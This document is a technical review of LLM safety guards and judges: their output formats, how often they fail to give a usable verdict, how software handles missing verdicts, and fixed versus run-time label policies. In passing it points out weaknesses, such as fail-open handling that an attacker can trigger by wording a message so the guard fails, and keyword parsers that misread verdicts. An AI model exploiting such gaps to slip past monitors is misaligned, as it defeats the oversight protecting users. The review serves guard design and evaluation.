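GLiGuard's input lists each task, such as prompt safety, with its labels, and ends with the text to be judged. A marker precedes each label. Because every token can attend to every other, the state at each marker depends on its label, the other labels and the judged text. A small network turns this state into a score for the label. To choose between "safe" and "unsafe", GLiGuard converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each of the 14 harm categories gets an independent probability, and GLiGuard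 reports every category with a probability of at least 0.5. The operator can choose which supported tasks to include in each request.

On five sets of prompts, GLiGuard had an average F1 of 87.7 out of 100. F1 is high only if a guard catches most unsafe messages and most of the messages it flags are unsafe. PolyGuard, the best of the larger guards, scored 89.4, WildGuard 88.0 and Llama Guard 4 82.5. GLiGuard needs only one pass through a small model and answered up to 17 times faster than the guards that write text.

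GLiGuard can't produce degenerate text, but its outputs can contradict each other. One task might label a prompt "safe" while another reports a category of harm. Fixed rules settle such conflicts, and the prompt is labeled unsafe if any category other than "benign" is reported. If no category reaches 0.5, GLiGuard takes the one with the highest probability. For example, if a prompt gets 0.35 for one kind of harm, 0.30 for "benign" and less for everything else, GLiGuard reports the harm and labels the prompt unsafe, even if the safety task labeled it "safe". The low probabilities show that no category fits well, but an operator would see this only by looking at the scores.

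### LLaDA-Guard: which label explains the text?

Most guards read a text and predict its label. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, reverse the question and ask under which label the text would be more probable. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, is based on a masked diffusion model, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and doesn't have to write from left to right. Its score is

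s = log p(judged text | unsafe) − log p(judged text | safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the probability of "unsafe" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

The model can't calculate these probabilities exactly, so it estimates them. It hides a random 15% of the judged text, shows the label "unsafe" and measures how probable the hidden words are. It does the same with "safe", and then scales the result up to the length of the whole text. In a text of 20 tokens, it would hide three. Suppose these three together are 1.5 times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe". The score is then

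s = (20/3) × ln 1.5 ≈ 2.7

which gives a probability of about 94% for "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard averages three random selections for each label, so a verdict takes six such estimates.

Like the reversed questions of Holtzman and colleagues, this method prevents synonyms of "unsafe" from competing with that word. It also uses evidence from throughout the text. Lek and colleagues argue that guards trained to predict a single verdict token learn to react to a few suspicious words. When they revealed prompts bit by bit, the other guards' probabilities often jumped to near-certainty at a phrase such as "credit card details", while LLaDA-Guard's changed more gradually.

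LLaDA-Guard's average F1 across six test sets was 84.9, about the same as WildGuard's 84.8 and somewhat above the 82.8 of the largest Qwen3Guard. It had a clearer advantage in calibration, which is how well a guard's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The average gap between the two was about 9 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and 14 for Qwen3Guard. On harmless prompts with alarming words, such as questions about killing a mosquito, LLaDA-Guard was right 88% of the time and WildGuard 77%, though Llama Guard 3 reached 95%.

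A text may be very improbable under both labels, and comparing the two can still hide this poor fit. Lek and colleagues address this in training by adding a second objective that rewards the model for making the text probable under its correct label. Without it, the model would only have to rank the two labels correctly.

LLaDA-Guard can still write, unlike a guard with a classification head. Lek and colleagues had it hide the words that contributed most to an unsafe score and fill the gaps with the label set to "safe". It changed a request for the best ways to "cause the end of the world" into one for the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe". Another guard classified 60.7% of such rewrites as safe. This tests only safety, so a rewrite could pass without making sense or preserving any of what the user wanted to know.

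## How often do guards and judges fail to give a usable verdict?

Published failure rates range from almost zero to more than half of all outputs. Most were measured on judges and few on guards. Judges are language models that assess an answer, a piece of code or a security threat, which is often harder than spotting an unsafe message. A high rate may result from a format that invites long text, but it can also result from a small model, poor training, a low token limit or a faulty parser (the software that extracts the verdict from the output).

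### Guards and safety judges

A guard that has learned to write short labels rarely fails to give a usable verdict. In the experiment by Alderete and colleagues, fewer than 0.07% of the verdicts matched neither label. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports that two of ten guards sometimes wrote ordinary replies instead of verdicts, at rates of 13.6% and 11.1% as measured by automated detection.

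General models that serve as safety judges differ just as much. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four that had to give verdicts in JSON. Three returned a readable verdict on every call, but the fourth, Gemini-Flash, gave unreadable output on 55 of 300 items. Among the 735 comparisons that remained, another 153 contained malformed JSON. Since all four had to use JSON, the format alone can't explain why only one failed.

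### A verifier that didn't stop

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to verify code. The verifier reads a programming problem with two to five solutions, reasons at length, and then names the one correct solution inside a box. The table shows the share of answers without a readable verdict for three training methods and three model sizes.

| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
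|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| RAFT | 26.6% | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 0.7% | 6.8% | 4.0% |

In DPO, the model learns from a fixed collection of better and worse answers. In RAFT, it learns only from its own correct answers. GRPO rewards the model's own correct answers and subtracts a point whenever an answer breaks the format.

The smallest DPO model gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time because it often didn't stop writing. Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute this to its size, since the larger DPO models rarely failed. But the smallest GRPO model was just as small, used the same answer format and failed less than 1% of the time, so training also mattered. The penalty for malformed answers probably helped, but it didn't guarantee readable verdicts, since the two larger GRPO models failed more often than their DPO counterparts.

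### Short answers and answers cut off

Small models can also fail without writing much. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. Of the judgments, 94.2% contained a readable verdict. The smallest model, gemma-3-1b-it, failed to give one 23% of the time, which leaves a failure rate of about 3% for the other six. Its outputs averaged only 131 characters, while the other models' averages ranged from 738 to 3,324. Long loops must have been rare, because even a few would have raised that average considerably.

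Strong models also fail to give a verdict if they run out of tokens. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked models whether code contained a security flaw and varied the output limit. With 1,024 tokens, gpt-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of samples. This fell to 0.6% with 4,096 tokens and to zero with 32,768. The prompt asked for the verdict on the first line of the answer, so the model had presumably used up its tokens on reasoning before answering. At 4,096 tokens, deepseek-r1 still gave no verdict in 11.0% of samples.

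Truncated answers and loops look the same to a parser because both lack a verdict. Testers can separate them by raising the token limit, since a truncated answer will eventually finish but a loop will usually fill the extra space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached even the 32,768-token limit in 10% of its samples, and testers would have to read those outputs to see whether it was looping or still reasoning.

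The failure rate also depends on the questions. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often a search pattern found no answer in models' replies to multiple-choice questions. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the rate was 5.2% on the easy science questions of ARC and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro, a much harder test. Larger models usually had lower rates, but on the graduate-level questions of GPQA, the rate for Apertus rose from 4.9% at 8 billion parameters to 21.2% at 70 billion.

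### Kinds of unusable output

Most of these studies count failures without describing them, but Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, read every output by hand. They asked eight models to sort threats to 5G mobile networks into the six STRIDE categories, which include spoofing and tampering. They prompted the models to list only the categories and limited each output to 100 tokens. The table gives invented examples of the kinds of invalid output they found, adapted to a guard that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" about the cough-syrup reply.

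| Kind of output | Example | Would a simple parser find a verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation without a label | The reply is about when to take a medicine. | No |
| Label outside the list | medical | No |
| Conflicting labels | safe. Corrected answer: unsafe | Yes, possibly the wrong one |
| Label that contradicts its explanation | unsafe, because the advice is harmless | Yes, possibly the wrong one |
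| Missing or incomplete answer | uns | No |
| Unrelated content | a few lines of program code | No |

An automatic count would report fewer failures than a human reader would, because it would miss the conflicting labels and the contradictory explanation, which each contain a valid label. None of the models replied that it couldn't decide, which would have been a valid reason to give no label.

Pourhanifeh and colleagues found more invalid outputs in small models and, generally, when they left out the chat template, but there were large exceptions. The table shows the results with sampling, and each figure covers 60 outputs. Foundation-Sec is Llama 3.1 further trained on cybersecurity texts.

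| Model | No examples, with template | No examples, without | Four examples, with template | Four examples, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 27% | 70% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 40% | 27% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42% |

When the prompt included worked examples, the two smallest models failed more often with the template than without it. The examples marked every category with an X or an O, but the instructions asked for a list of the categories that applied, and this mismatch may have confused the models. The study used only six threats, so one difficult threat could account for a sixth of the outputs in any cell.

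This list has no separate category for loops, but *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) has one. It checked 500 answers by hand and found that the parser had failed on 1.3% of them. Of these failures, 47% contained several contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were endless repetition or similar output. But 1.3% of 500 is only six or seven answers, so the last group is one or two answers.

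An output can also be correctly formatted but empty. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that some models returned valid JSON with no content when judging code comments. A monitoring system that counted only parsing errors would record these outputs as successes.

### What software does without a verdict

The operator of a guard has to decide in advance what happens to a message when the verdict is missing. The cautious choice is to block it. Mozilla.ai's library does this for *WildGuard*, and *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit, describes a function that returns "harmful" if parsing fails. Software can also let the message through, sometimes unintentionally. Mozilla.ai's rule for Llama Guard 3 would do so if the model's output were blank.

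Another function in NVIDIA's toolkit searches the output for keywords. It treats "unsafe" or "yes" as a verdict of unsafe, and "safe" or "no" as a verdict of safe. If a guard answered the user by mistake and wrote "There is no need to eat first", the function would count the word "no" as a verdict of safe.

Software could also run the guard again after a failure. If failures were independent and occurred 5% of the time, one retry would reduce them to 0.25%. But with greedy decoding, the same prompt normally produces the same output, so the retry has to change something, such as the temperature or the token limit. Even with sampling, some messages may fail repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez found that ten judgments of the same item carried only as much information as one or two independent ones, at least on the more balanced of their two test sets. They measured this for verdicts, but missing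 verdicts could also recur on the same messages.

Evaluators can also drop cases without a verdict from their statistics. Suppose a guard receives 1,000 messages, 100 unsafe and 900 safe, and gives no verdict on 50 of them, 20 unsafe and 30 safe. Among the rest, it catches 90% of the unsafe messages (72 of 80) and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones (87 of 870).

| Treatment of missing verdicts | Recall | False-alarm rate |
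|---|---|---|
| Block | 92/100 = 92% | 117/900 = 13.0% |
| Allow | 72/100 = 72% | 87/900 = 9.7% |
| Retry, if every retry gives a verdict of the usual accuracy | 90/100 = 90% | 90/900 = 10.0% |
| Drop the case | 72/80 = 90% | 87/870 = 10.0% |

A keyword search would give results between those of blocking and allowing, depending on which words the failed outputs contained. Dropping the cases gives the same figures as a perfect retry, as if the guard always gave a verdict. If the evaluation reported 90% recall on that basis, an operator who allowed every message without a verdict would catch only 72% of unsafe messages.

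The gap between blocking and allowing depends on where the failures occur. If f is the share of unsafe messages without a verdict and r is the recall on the others, then

recall when blocking = (1 − f)r + f

recall when allowing = (1 − f)r

and the difference is f. Here f is 20%, even though the guard fails on only 5% of all messages. If the failures were spread evenly, the difference would be 5 percentage points. An evaluation should therefore report failures separately for safe and unsafe messages. Allowing is especially risky if an attacker can word a message so that the guard fails, because f then approaches 100% for those messages.

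Published results also depend on whether unusable verdicts are dropped or counted. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Gemini-Flash changed its verdict after a rewrite in 7.6% of cases if unreadable comparisons are dropped, and in 26.6% if each counts as a change. Venkatkrishna and colleagues counted missing verdicts as wrong, and by that measure the smallest DPO verifier chose the right solution in 21.1% of answers, below the 32.1% expected from guessing. Among the answers that contained a verdict, it was right in about 49%, compared with about 45% for the smallest GRPO model. Dropping the failures would therefore make the DPO verifier look better, even though it is less reliable. Its higher score may only mean that it finished more often on easy problems.

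The effect is sometimes smaller. Zhang and Martinez recalculated their results with missing verdicts counted as positive, counted as negative, or dropped. The sum of the two error rates changed by at most 0.061, and by less than 0.02 for five of the seven models.

### When the parser is at fault

A model can give a clear verdict that the software fails to recognize. Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters to classify entries in security logs. Their parser looked for the field name "THREAT_TYPE", but the model wrote "Threat Type". The parser discarded every threat answer without reporting an error, so the model's measured accuracy on threats was 0%. A more tolerant parser raised it to 76% on the same 50 outputs. Accuracy on severity was 58% with both parsers, because the strict one could read that field.

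The misspelled field name explains the zero, but perhaps not the whole increase to 76%. The tolerant parser also merged detailed labels into broad categories, which makes a match easier. It also cut off the output wherever the model had started writing a new input of its own, which Garware and Zisad call "loop truncation". This recovers a usable verdict from text that ran on too long, but hides how often the model failed to stop.

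Formatting can also cause a parser to miss a verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that Ministral-3-8B sometimes put its verdict in bold, which made their parser miss it on 14.1% of items, compared with 0.5% for a parser that ignored the bold marks. Another model, VulnLLM-R-7B, wrote "Correct Answer:" instead of "Verdict:" on 27% of items, as it had learned to do in training. But 57 of the 61 open models they ran themselves had an unreadable verdict in less than 5% of samples, and replacing the parser with a language model changed the typical score by only 0.001.

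A language model that reads the output handles unexpected wording better, but it may report a verdict that isn't there. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave three models about 5,200 outputs without a verdict line and asked what each analysis had concluded. The models declined to answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Some of the outputs probably did contain a conclusion in other words, but grok-4.3 answered "not vulnerable" for each of 86 empty outputs. A guard system with a reader that did this would let a message through whenever the guard returned nothing.

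Software that reads token probabilities can make a similar error. Zhang and colleagues note that WildGuard's verdict isn't the first token it writes, so a program that reads the first token scores a label that has almost no probability there. They also warn that if a program adds a second start-of-text token to a prompt that already has one, every position shifts by one. In that case no output is missing, so a parse-failure rate of zero doesn't prove the verdicts are right.

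### The missing comparison

These rates can't show that open formats cause failures, because the studies differ in model size, training, task, prompt and token limit as well as format. No published experiment appears to have switched one guard from fixed labels to free-form tags, kept everything else the same and counted the unusable verdicts.

*Protect* (2025) comes closest. For each safety category, it trained one base model in four formats: a label alone, reasoning before the label, an explanation after it, or both. This design can isolate the effect of the text around a verdict, but it can't test free-form tags because all four versions use a fixed label such as "Passed" for the verdict. Lek and colleagues also compared two methods on the same guard, and found that asking which label better explains a reply scored about four F1 points higher than predicting the label directly. But the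 guard writes at most one label with either method.

Outside safety, Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared verifiers that reasoned briefly with verifiers that reasoned at length. Both kinds used GRPO and had a limit of 4,096 tokens during training. The verifiers that reasoned at length failed more often at every model size. Their failure rates were 0.5% for the smallest models, 1.5% for the middle size and 3.8% for the largest, compared with 0.01%, 0% and 0.15% for those that reasoned briefly. The two kinds started from different base models, so reasoning length may not be the only cause.

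Two of the prompts Zhang and Martinez tested were identical except that one also asked for a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. With that prompt, gemma-3-1b-it gave fewer than three readable verdicts in ten attempts on 119 of 250 items. No other combination of model, prompt and test set had more than 13 such items. The rating has fixed options, so a small model can fail without being asked for free-form text, simply because it has one more instruction to follow.

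A decisive experiment would have to separate free wording from length, since most open formats are also long. It could train one base model in four versions, with the same messages and the same number of training steps:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | one category from a list | yes or no to each of 40 listed questions |
| Free wording | one tag of up to five words | as many tags as the guard finds suitable |

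If free wording causes the failures, the short tags should fail more often than the single category. If length causes them, the 40 fixed answers should fail about as often as the open-ended list of tags. The experimenters would need to repeat the training with several random seeds so that one unlucky run couldn't decide the result. They should test both greedy decoding and sampling, and raise the token limit for any answer that reaches it. The test messages should include long conversations and replies already stuck in a loop, where copying is most likely.

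Good guards rarely fail, so the test also has to be large. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 4,700 messages per version. If a test of 300 messages found no failures, the true rate could still be 1%.

Counting parse failures alone would miss nonsensical free-form tags, however, because any string of words can pass as a tag. A parser would accept "urgent brand page" as readily as "phishing", so the open versions would seem never to fail. People would have to read a sample of outputs from all four versions, without knowing how the guard was trained, and decide whether each answer made sense and described the message.

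## What can a fixed set of labels not say?

A guard with a fixed label set can report only the risks on its list. If a message contains a new kind of harm, or has no meaning, the guard must still return one of the permitted labels. The answer can be correctly formatted but wrong, or right for the wrong reason. An operator can add a missing label only after someone notices that it is missing.

### When a new risk has no label

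Suppose a guard's list contains only violence, hate speech and self-harm, and a user asks for help writing a phishing email. If the guard outputs "safe", the request goes through. If it outputs "unsafe" and "hate speech", the filter blocks the request, but a moderator sees a false reason and the case is counted in the wrong category. Some formats allow "unsafe" without a category, so the decision can be right, but the output doesn't show what kind of risk the guard detected.

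Guards can tell safe prompts from unsafe ones fairly well even when the harm is unfamiliar. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), the developers removed four randomly chosen risk topics from a guard's training data. The guard still recognized prompts on those topics as unsafe, apparently because it had learned signs of harm that the topics share with others.

A violation without such signs is much harder to catch. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) tested several guards on DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations governed by operators' own rules. Such a rule might limit each reply to three sentences, and a fourth sentence doesn't look dangerous. Qwen3Guard, which keeps to its own taxonomy, found only about 2% of the violations, while DynaGuard-8B, which reads the operator's rules, found 69%. Qwen3Guard's accuracy was still about 52%, because roughly half of the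 conversations broke no rule and "safe" was the correct label for them.

Training can also determine which label a guard picks when it has to choose from a fixed set. Llama Guard learned from its training examples to answer "safe" when the violated categories were missing from its list, and so to treat that list as a complete definition of harm. This suits an operator who left out a category on purpose, but the guard can't distinguish a deliberate omission from a risk the operator never thought of.

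### When the text has no meaning

The labels "safe" and "unsafe" only make sense for text that has a meaning to judge. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, found that Llama Guard labeled 73% of degenerate replies unsafe, compared with 16% of other replies, although the degenerate replies contained no harmful content. Blocking a useless reply may not bother the user much, but a developer who sees a rise in "unsafe" labels would look for harmful content when the actual problem is that the main model has started repeating itself.

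Ordinary software can detect many loops before the guard reads them, for example by counting the distinct words. Word salad would pass this check because its words vary, so a guard would need a label for it.

Someone must still decide how to treat texts that get a third label. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset for training guards. Its human annotators could choose "Needs Caution" when they lacked the context to judge a text. The instructions give the example "Off-course you want to hurt me!", which could be a joke, an accusation or a line from a story. Before training, the researchers converted every "Needs Caution" label to "safe", which made the guard more permissive than converting them to "unsafe" would have. They suggest that a gaming chatbot can tolerate more dark humour than a product for businesses.

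Qwen3Guard catches far fewer unsafe prompts if its "controversial" label counts as safe. A third label like this helps most when a person reviews the messages that receive it.

### How "Other" became nine categories

The Aegis 2.0 annotators could also report risks that the list didn't cover. The taxonomy began with 12 core categories, such as violence, threats and privacy. If a text was harmful but fitted none of them, the annotator chose "Other", then picked a risk from a list of further suggestions or described it in free text, with an explanation. Twelve annotators worked on the project, and at least three labelled each item.

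The researchers later merged these descriptions into nine more categories:

- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorized advice
- political content, misinformation and conspiracy
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademarks and plagiarism
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware
- manipulation

This is a small version of the merging that large tagging projects need, except that here people wrote the original descriptions. The guard trained on the data never writes such descriptions itself. If its prompt lists only the core categories, it answers "Other" for the remaining risks.

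Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the longer list was useful. They trained guards on the same conversations with the same safe and unsafe labels, and changed only which categories the prompt and the answers could contain. Adding the nine categories raised the average F1 on four tests from 0.787 to 0.803. The largest gain was on the replies in XSTest, from 0.789 to 0.847, while the score on OpenAI's moderation dataset fell from 0.789 to 0.759. The overall gain is small, but it suggests that naming more risks can help a guard distinguish safe text from unsafe text. Ghosh and colleagues note that one of the test collections contains many cases of phishing, malware and unauthorized advice, which the core categories don't cover.

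The procedure keeps free text away from the software that blocks messages. A badly worded description can't cause a parse failure, because a researcher reads it before it becomes a category. But the procedure is slow, because a new risk has no name until people have collected enough examples and updated the list.

### ProGuard: a guard that can name a category itself

The guard in *ProGuard* can suggest a name for an unlisted risk. It judges text and images, and its larger version has 7 billion parameters. The developers trained it on about 87,000 examples, using a taxonomy of 11 categories with 28 subcategories.

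The taxonomy is part of the guard's prompt, and software changes it for every training example by shuffling the category numbers, showing either one or two levels of categories, and randomly removing some of them. The guard must answer with the number of the correct category if it is still on the list. Otherwise, it must still label the text unsafe and write a category name of about four words. The prompt tells it not to force the text into an unrelated category. Llama Guard's training also removed categories, but it taught the model to label a text safe when the categories the text violated were missing from the prompt.

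#### How the reward works

The developers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from their scores. The score of an answer is

r = F × (r_request + r_reply + r_category)

F is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. The guard earns one point for the correct safety label on the user's request and another for the correct label on the reply. In r_category, it earns 0.5 points if it correctly decides whether the risk is on the list, and up to 0.5 more for the right number or a good name. It earns nothing in r_category for a completely safe conversation, because there is no risk to categorize.

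To score a name, software compares its embedding with those of the synonyms in a prepared bank. The bank for "Fraud and Scams" includes "Fraudulent Operations" and "Misleading Offers and Schemes". The score depends on the highest and the average similarity:

name score = max[(highest − 0.7) / 0.6, (average − 0.6) / 0.8, 0]

Each fraction reaches 0.5 when its similarity is 1. The threshold for the average is lower so that a rough guess in the right area can earn some score before the guard finds a precise name. For example, a highest similarity of 0.85 and an average of 0.70 give fractions of 0.25 and 0.125, so the name scores 0.25.

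In the invented example below, a user asks for a phishing email, the assistant refuses, and the guard model's prompt doesn't include the fraud category. All four answers label the request unsafe and the refusal safe.

| Answer about the category | Valid format? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "online scam email", with a name score of 0.25 | yes | 2.75 |
| "urgent brand page", with a name score of 0 | yes | 2.50 |
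| the number of an unrelated category | yes | 2.00 |
| "online scam email", but the output never closes properly | no | 0 |

If correct formatting added a separate bonus, the last answer would keep 2.75 points even though software couldn't read it. Multiplying the whole sum by F reduces its score to zero. The training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If these four answers formed a group, the first would get +0.87 and the last −1.68, so training would make the malformed answer much less likely. An answer that loops until it reaches the length limit would also score zero.

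"Urgent brand page" meets the format condition and scores only 0.25 points less than the sensible name and 0.5 points more than the unrelated category. Only the name score discourages incoherent names, and it can't distinguish them from a sensible name whose similarities both fall below the thresholds.

#### What happened when half the categories were missing

For the main test, the developers randomly removed half the categories from several taxonomies. They measured how well each model detected that a risk was not on the list, then scored the names it suggested. The table gives the F1 for detection and the average name score, both out of 100.

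| Model | Noticing, Aegis 2.0 | Naming, Aegis 2.0 | Noticing, OpenAI dataset | Naming, OpenAI dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard, 7 billion parameters | 63.6 | 20.3 | 67.9 | 29.1 |
| ProGuard, 3 billion | 55.4 | 23.1 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.8 | 15.8 | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7 | 0.6 | 33.9 | 8.9 |

Gemini and GPT-4o-mini tended to choose a category from the list even when none fitted. ProGuard answered outside the list more often, but its F1 doesn't prove that it did so in the right cases. If the right category were missing for half of the unsafe cases, a guard that always answered "not on the list" would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 67. Even with all the Aegis 2.0 categories on the list, the larger ProGuard model picked the right one in 49% of cases, compared with 63% for Gemini and 25% for Llama Guard 4.

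The naming scores are low, and the comparison favours ProGuard because it was trained with the same formula the test uses. Gemini had no such training and still did better on the OpenAI dataset. But the developers wrote new synonym banks for the outside taxonomies, so ProGuard couldn't have memorized those synonyms.

Human experts also compared pairs of names that ProGuard had produced in training and chose the one that better matched the missing category. Each category had 30 pairs, and the two names in each pair had scores that differed by more than 0.1. The experts agreed with the formula's ranking over 80% of the time in every category, where guessing would give 50%. The formula therefore usually ranks the better name higher, but the experiment doesn't show whether a name that scores 20 out of 100 would be useful to a moderator.

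Two published ProGuard outputs look wrong, and a better category name could fix only the second. In the first, the prompt lists no categories. A user asks what unethical confinement practices a rusty cage in a photograph might imply, and the assistant discusses the dogs' welfare. ProGuard labels the question unsafe and names the category "Animal Cruelty". The name suits the topic, but the verdict looks wrong because the question seems to come from concern for the animals. In the second, a photograph shows a knife close to a hand. ProGuard mentions accidental injury in its reasoning but chooses the listed category "Self-Harm and Suicide". This looks like the kind of forced choice that its training was meant to prevent.

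### Policies supplied at run time

An operator can also change the list of labels, without letting the guard write its own, by supplying a policy at run time. The policy is a set of rules in the prompt that the guard applies to the current message. According to *SingGuard*, these rules can be the guard's whole built-in taxonomy, part of it, narrower or broader versions of its rules, or new rules for a particular field. An operator could add a rule for meaningless text, so that the guard no longer had to label a loop "safe" or "unsafe".

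Operators of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can rewrite its policy without retraining the model, but each request still has a fixed set of valid answers. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises operators to define each violation, give borderline examples, and specify the output exactly. The answer can be 0 or 1, or a short record that identifies the violated rule. The guide also recommends sending ambiguous cases to human reviewers.

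*AdaGuard* uses training to enforce such a list. Its guard reads a policy of 1 to 100 rules and a record of an AI agent's actions, writes a short analysis, and then lists the identifiers of the violated rules, or "NR" if there are none. An exactly correct list earns a reward of 1, and an invalid answer, including one with an identifier outside the policy, gets −1. Training therefore penalizes this guard whenever it goes outside its list, whereas ProGuard is rewarded for doing so when nothing on its list fits.

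Incomplete lists earn partial credit. If an agent violated rules R2 and R5 but the guard lists only R2, its F1 for the set of rules is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67. A second measure, which also considers the order, gives the same value here. The reward is

−0.5 + 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.67 ≈ 0.33

before a small deduction if the answer is long. The guard therefore gains something by finding one violation, but more by finding both.

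Older guards are harder to adapt. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Meta trained and evaluated each version of Llama Guard within a single taxonomy. *DynaGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard on operators' rules by adding one category called "Policy Violations" and putting all the rules under it. A hybrid design doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) outputs a category from a fixed set as its first token, but its prompt can include a custom policy. It found 22% of the violations in the DynaBench test by Feng and colleagues, more than Qwen3Guard but far fewer than DynaGuard.

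#### Does the guard follow the new list?

A new rule helps only if the guard bases its verdict on it. To test this, *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took conversations that violated an operator's policy and removed only the violated rules, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically for custom rules, switched in 36%. Qwen3-4B's lead may partly reflect a tendency to answer "safe", especially without reasoning, when its F1 under the full policy was much lower than DynaGuard's.

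When the researchers removed the whole policy, all three models answered "safe" almost every time. So DynaGuard reacted to the presence of rules but often failed to check whether any applied. Rearranging the same rules also lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% on average.

Training on contrasting examples is a possible remedy. Feng and colleagues kept the agent's actions the same and changed the policy, or kept the policy and changed the actions, so that the guard had to consider both. They also shuffled the rules and renamed their identifiers. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It pairs an image with a policy that permits it and another that forbids it, and trains the guard to give the image a higher unsafe score under the second.

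The results don't yet show that one guard can follow any policy equally well. On a test made by AdaGuard's developers, the 4-billion-parameter AdaGuard model had an accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 67.3% for DynaGuard-4B. On DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers made, DynaGuard-4B led with 74.2% to AdaGuard's 71.8%. Each model may have led because it does better on familiar kinds of policy.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their guard on four categories absent from its training policy: financial advice, legal advice, medical advice and requests for sexual or otherwise inappropriate images. Its F1 ranged from 0.699 for the image requests to 0.895 for medical advice. Adding training dialogues with rules about permitted topics raised all four scores, to between 0.748 and 0.941. The test prompts were synthetic, so real messages might be harder to judge.

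Longer policies can also reduce accuracy. *DynaGuard* reports that Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40, and OpenAI warns in its guide of a small but meaningful loss of accuracy when operators add policies to the same prompt. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the two models judged texts under several policies at once and gave completely correct answers for 46.3% and 43.6% of the texts. One mistake under any policy makes the whole answer wrong. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was 92.6% accurate on each policy would match the larger model's score.

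## Can a guard explain itself without unstable output?

A guard can explain its verdicts safely if a failure in the explanation can't affect the verdict. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the guard write the label before the explanation. A guard that reasons before it answers needs other protection, because a repetition loop in the reasoning can use up the tokens it needs for the label.

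### What a loop costs in each order

Suppose two guards judge the cough-syrup reply, each with a limit of 500 tokens. One writes its label and then explains it, while the other reasons before writing its label. Both get stuck repeating "the user asks when to take the dose".

| | Label first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "safe", then a loop until token 500 | a loop until token 500 |
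| Verdict | safe | none |
| Loss | the explanation | the explanation and the verdict |
| Earliest point at which software can act | after the label | after token 500, by a fallback rule |

If 1% of explanations loop, the label-first guard loses 1% of its explanations. The reasoning-first guard gives no verdict on 1% of messages.

The label-first guard keeps this advantage only if the software reads the label separately from the explanation. A program that waits for a complete JSON record will reject one that breaks off mid-explanation, even though the label came first. A keyword search can return the wrong label even when the text doesn't loop. For example, Mozilla.ai's rule for Llama Guard 3 looks for "unsafe" anywhere in the output, so it would count the answer "safe, because nothing here is unsafe" as unsafe.

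One drawback of writing the label first is that the explanation can't change the verdict, so if the label is wrong, the explanation will probably justify it anyway. Reasoning first is worth the extra risk only if it makes verdicts more accurate.

### ThinkGuard: training on explanations

ThinkGuard is built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Its training used BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and replies with human safety labels. GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model received the correct labels and wrote critiques justifying them. The guard then learned to write a label, the violated categories and a critique, in that order. The critique comes in a second turn, so an operator can stop after the verdict.

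*ThinkGuard* compares the result with the original guard and with a version trained on the same data without critiques. The last column shows the average F1 over four benchmarks.

| Guard | Accuracy on BeaverTails | Macro-F1 on BeaverTails | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 65.2% | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 trained on labels only | 79.1% | 75.4 | 72.3 |
| ThinkGuard | 81.2% | 76.4 | 74.8 |

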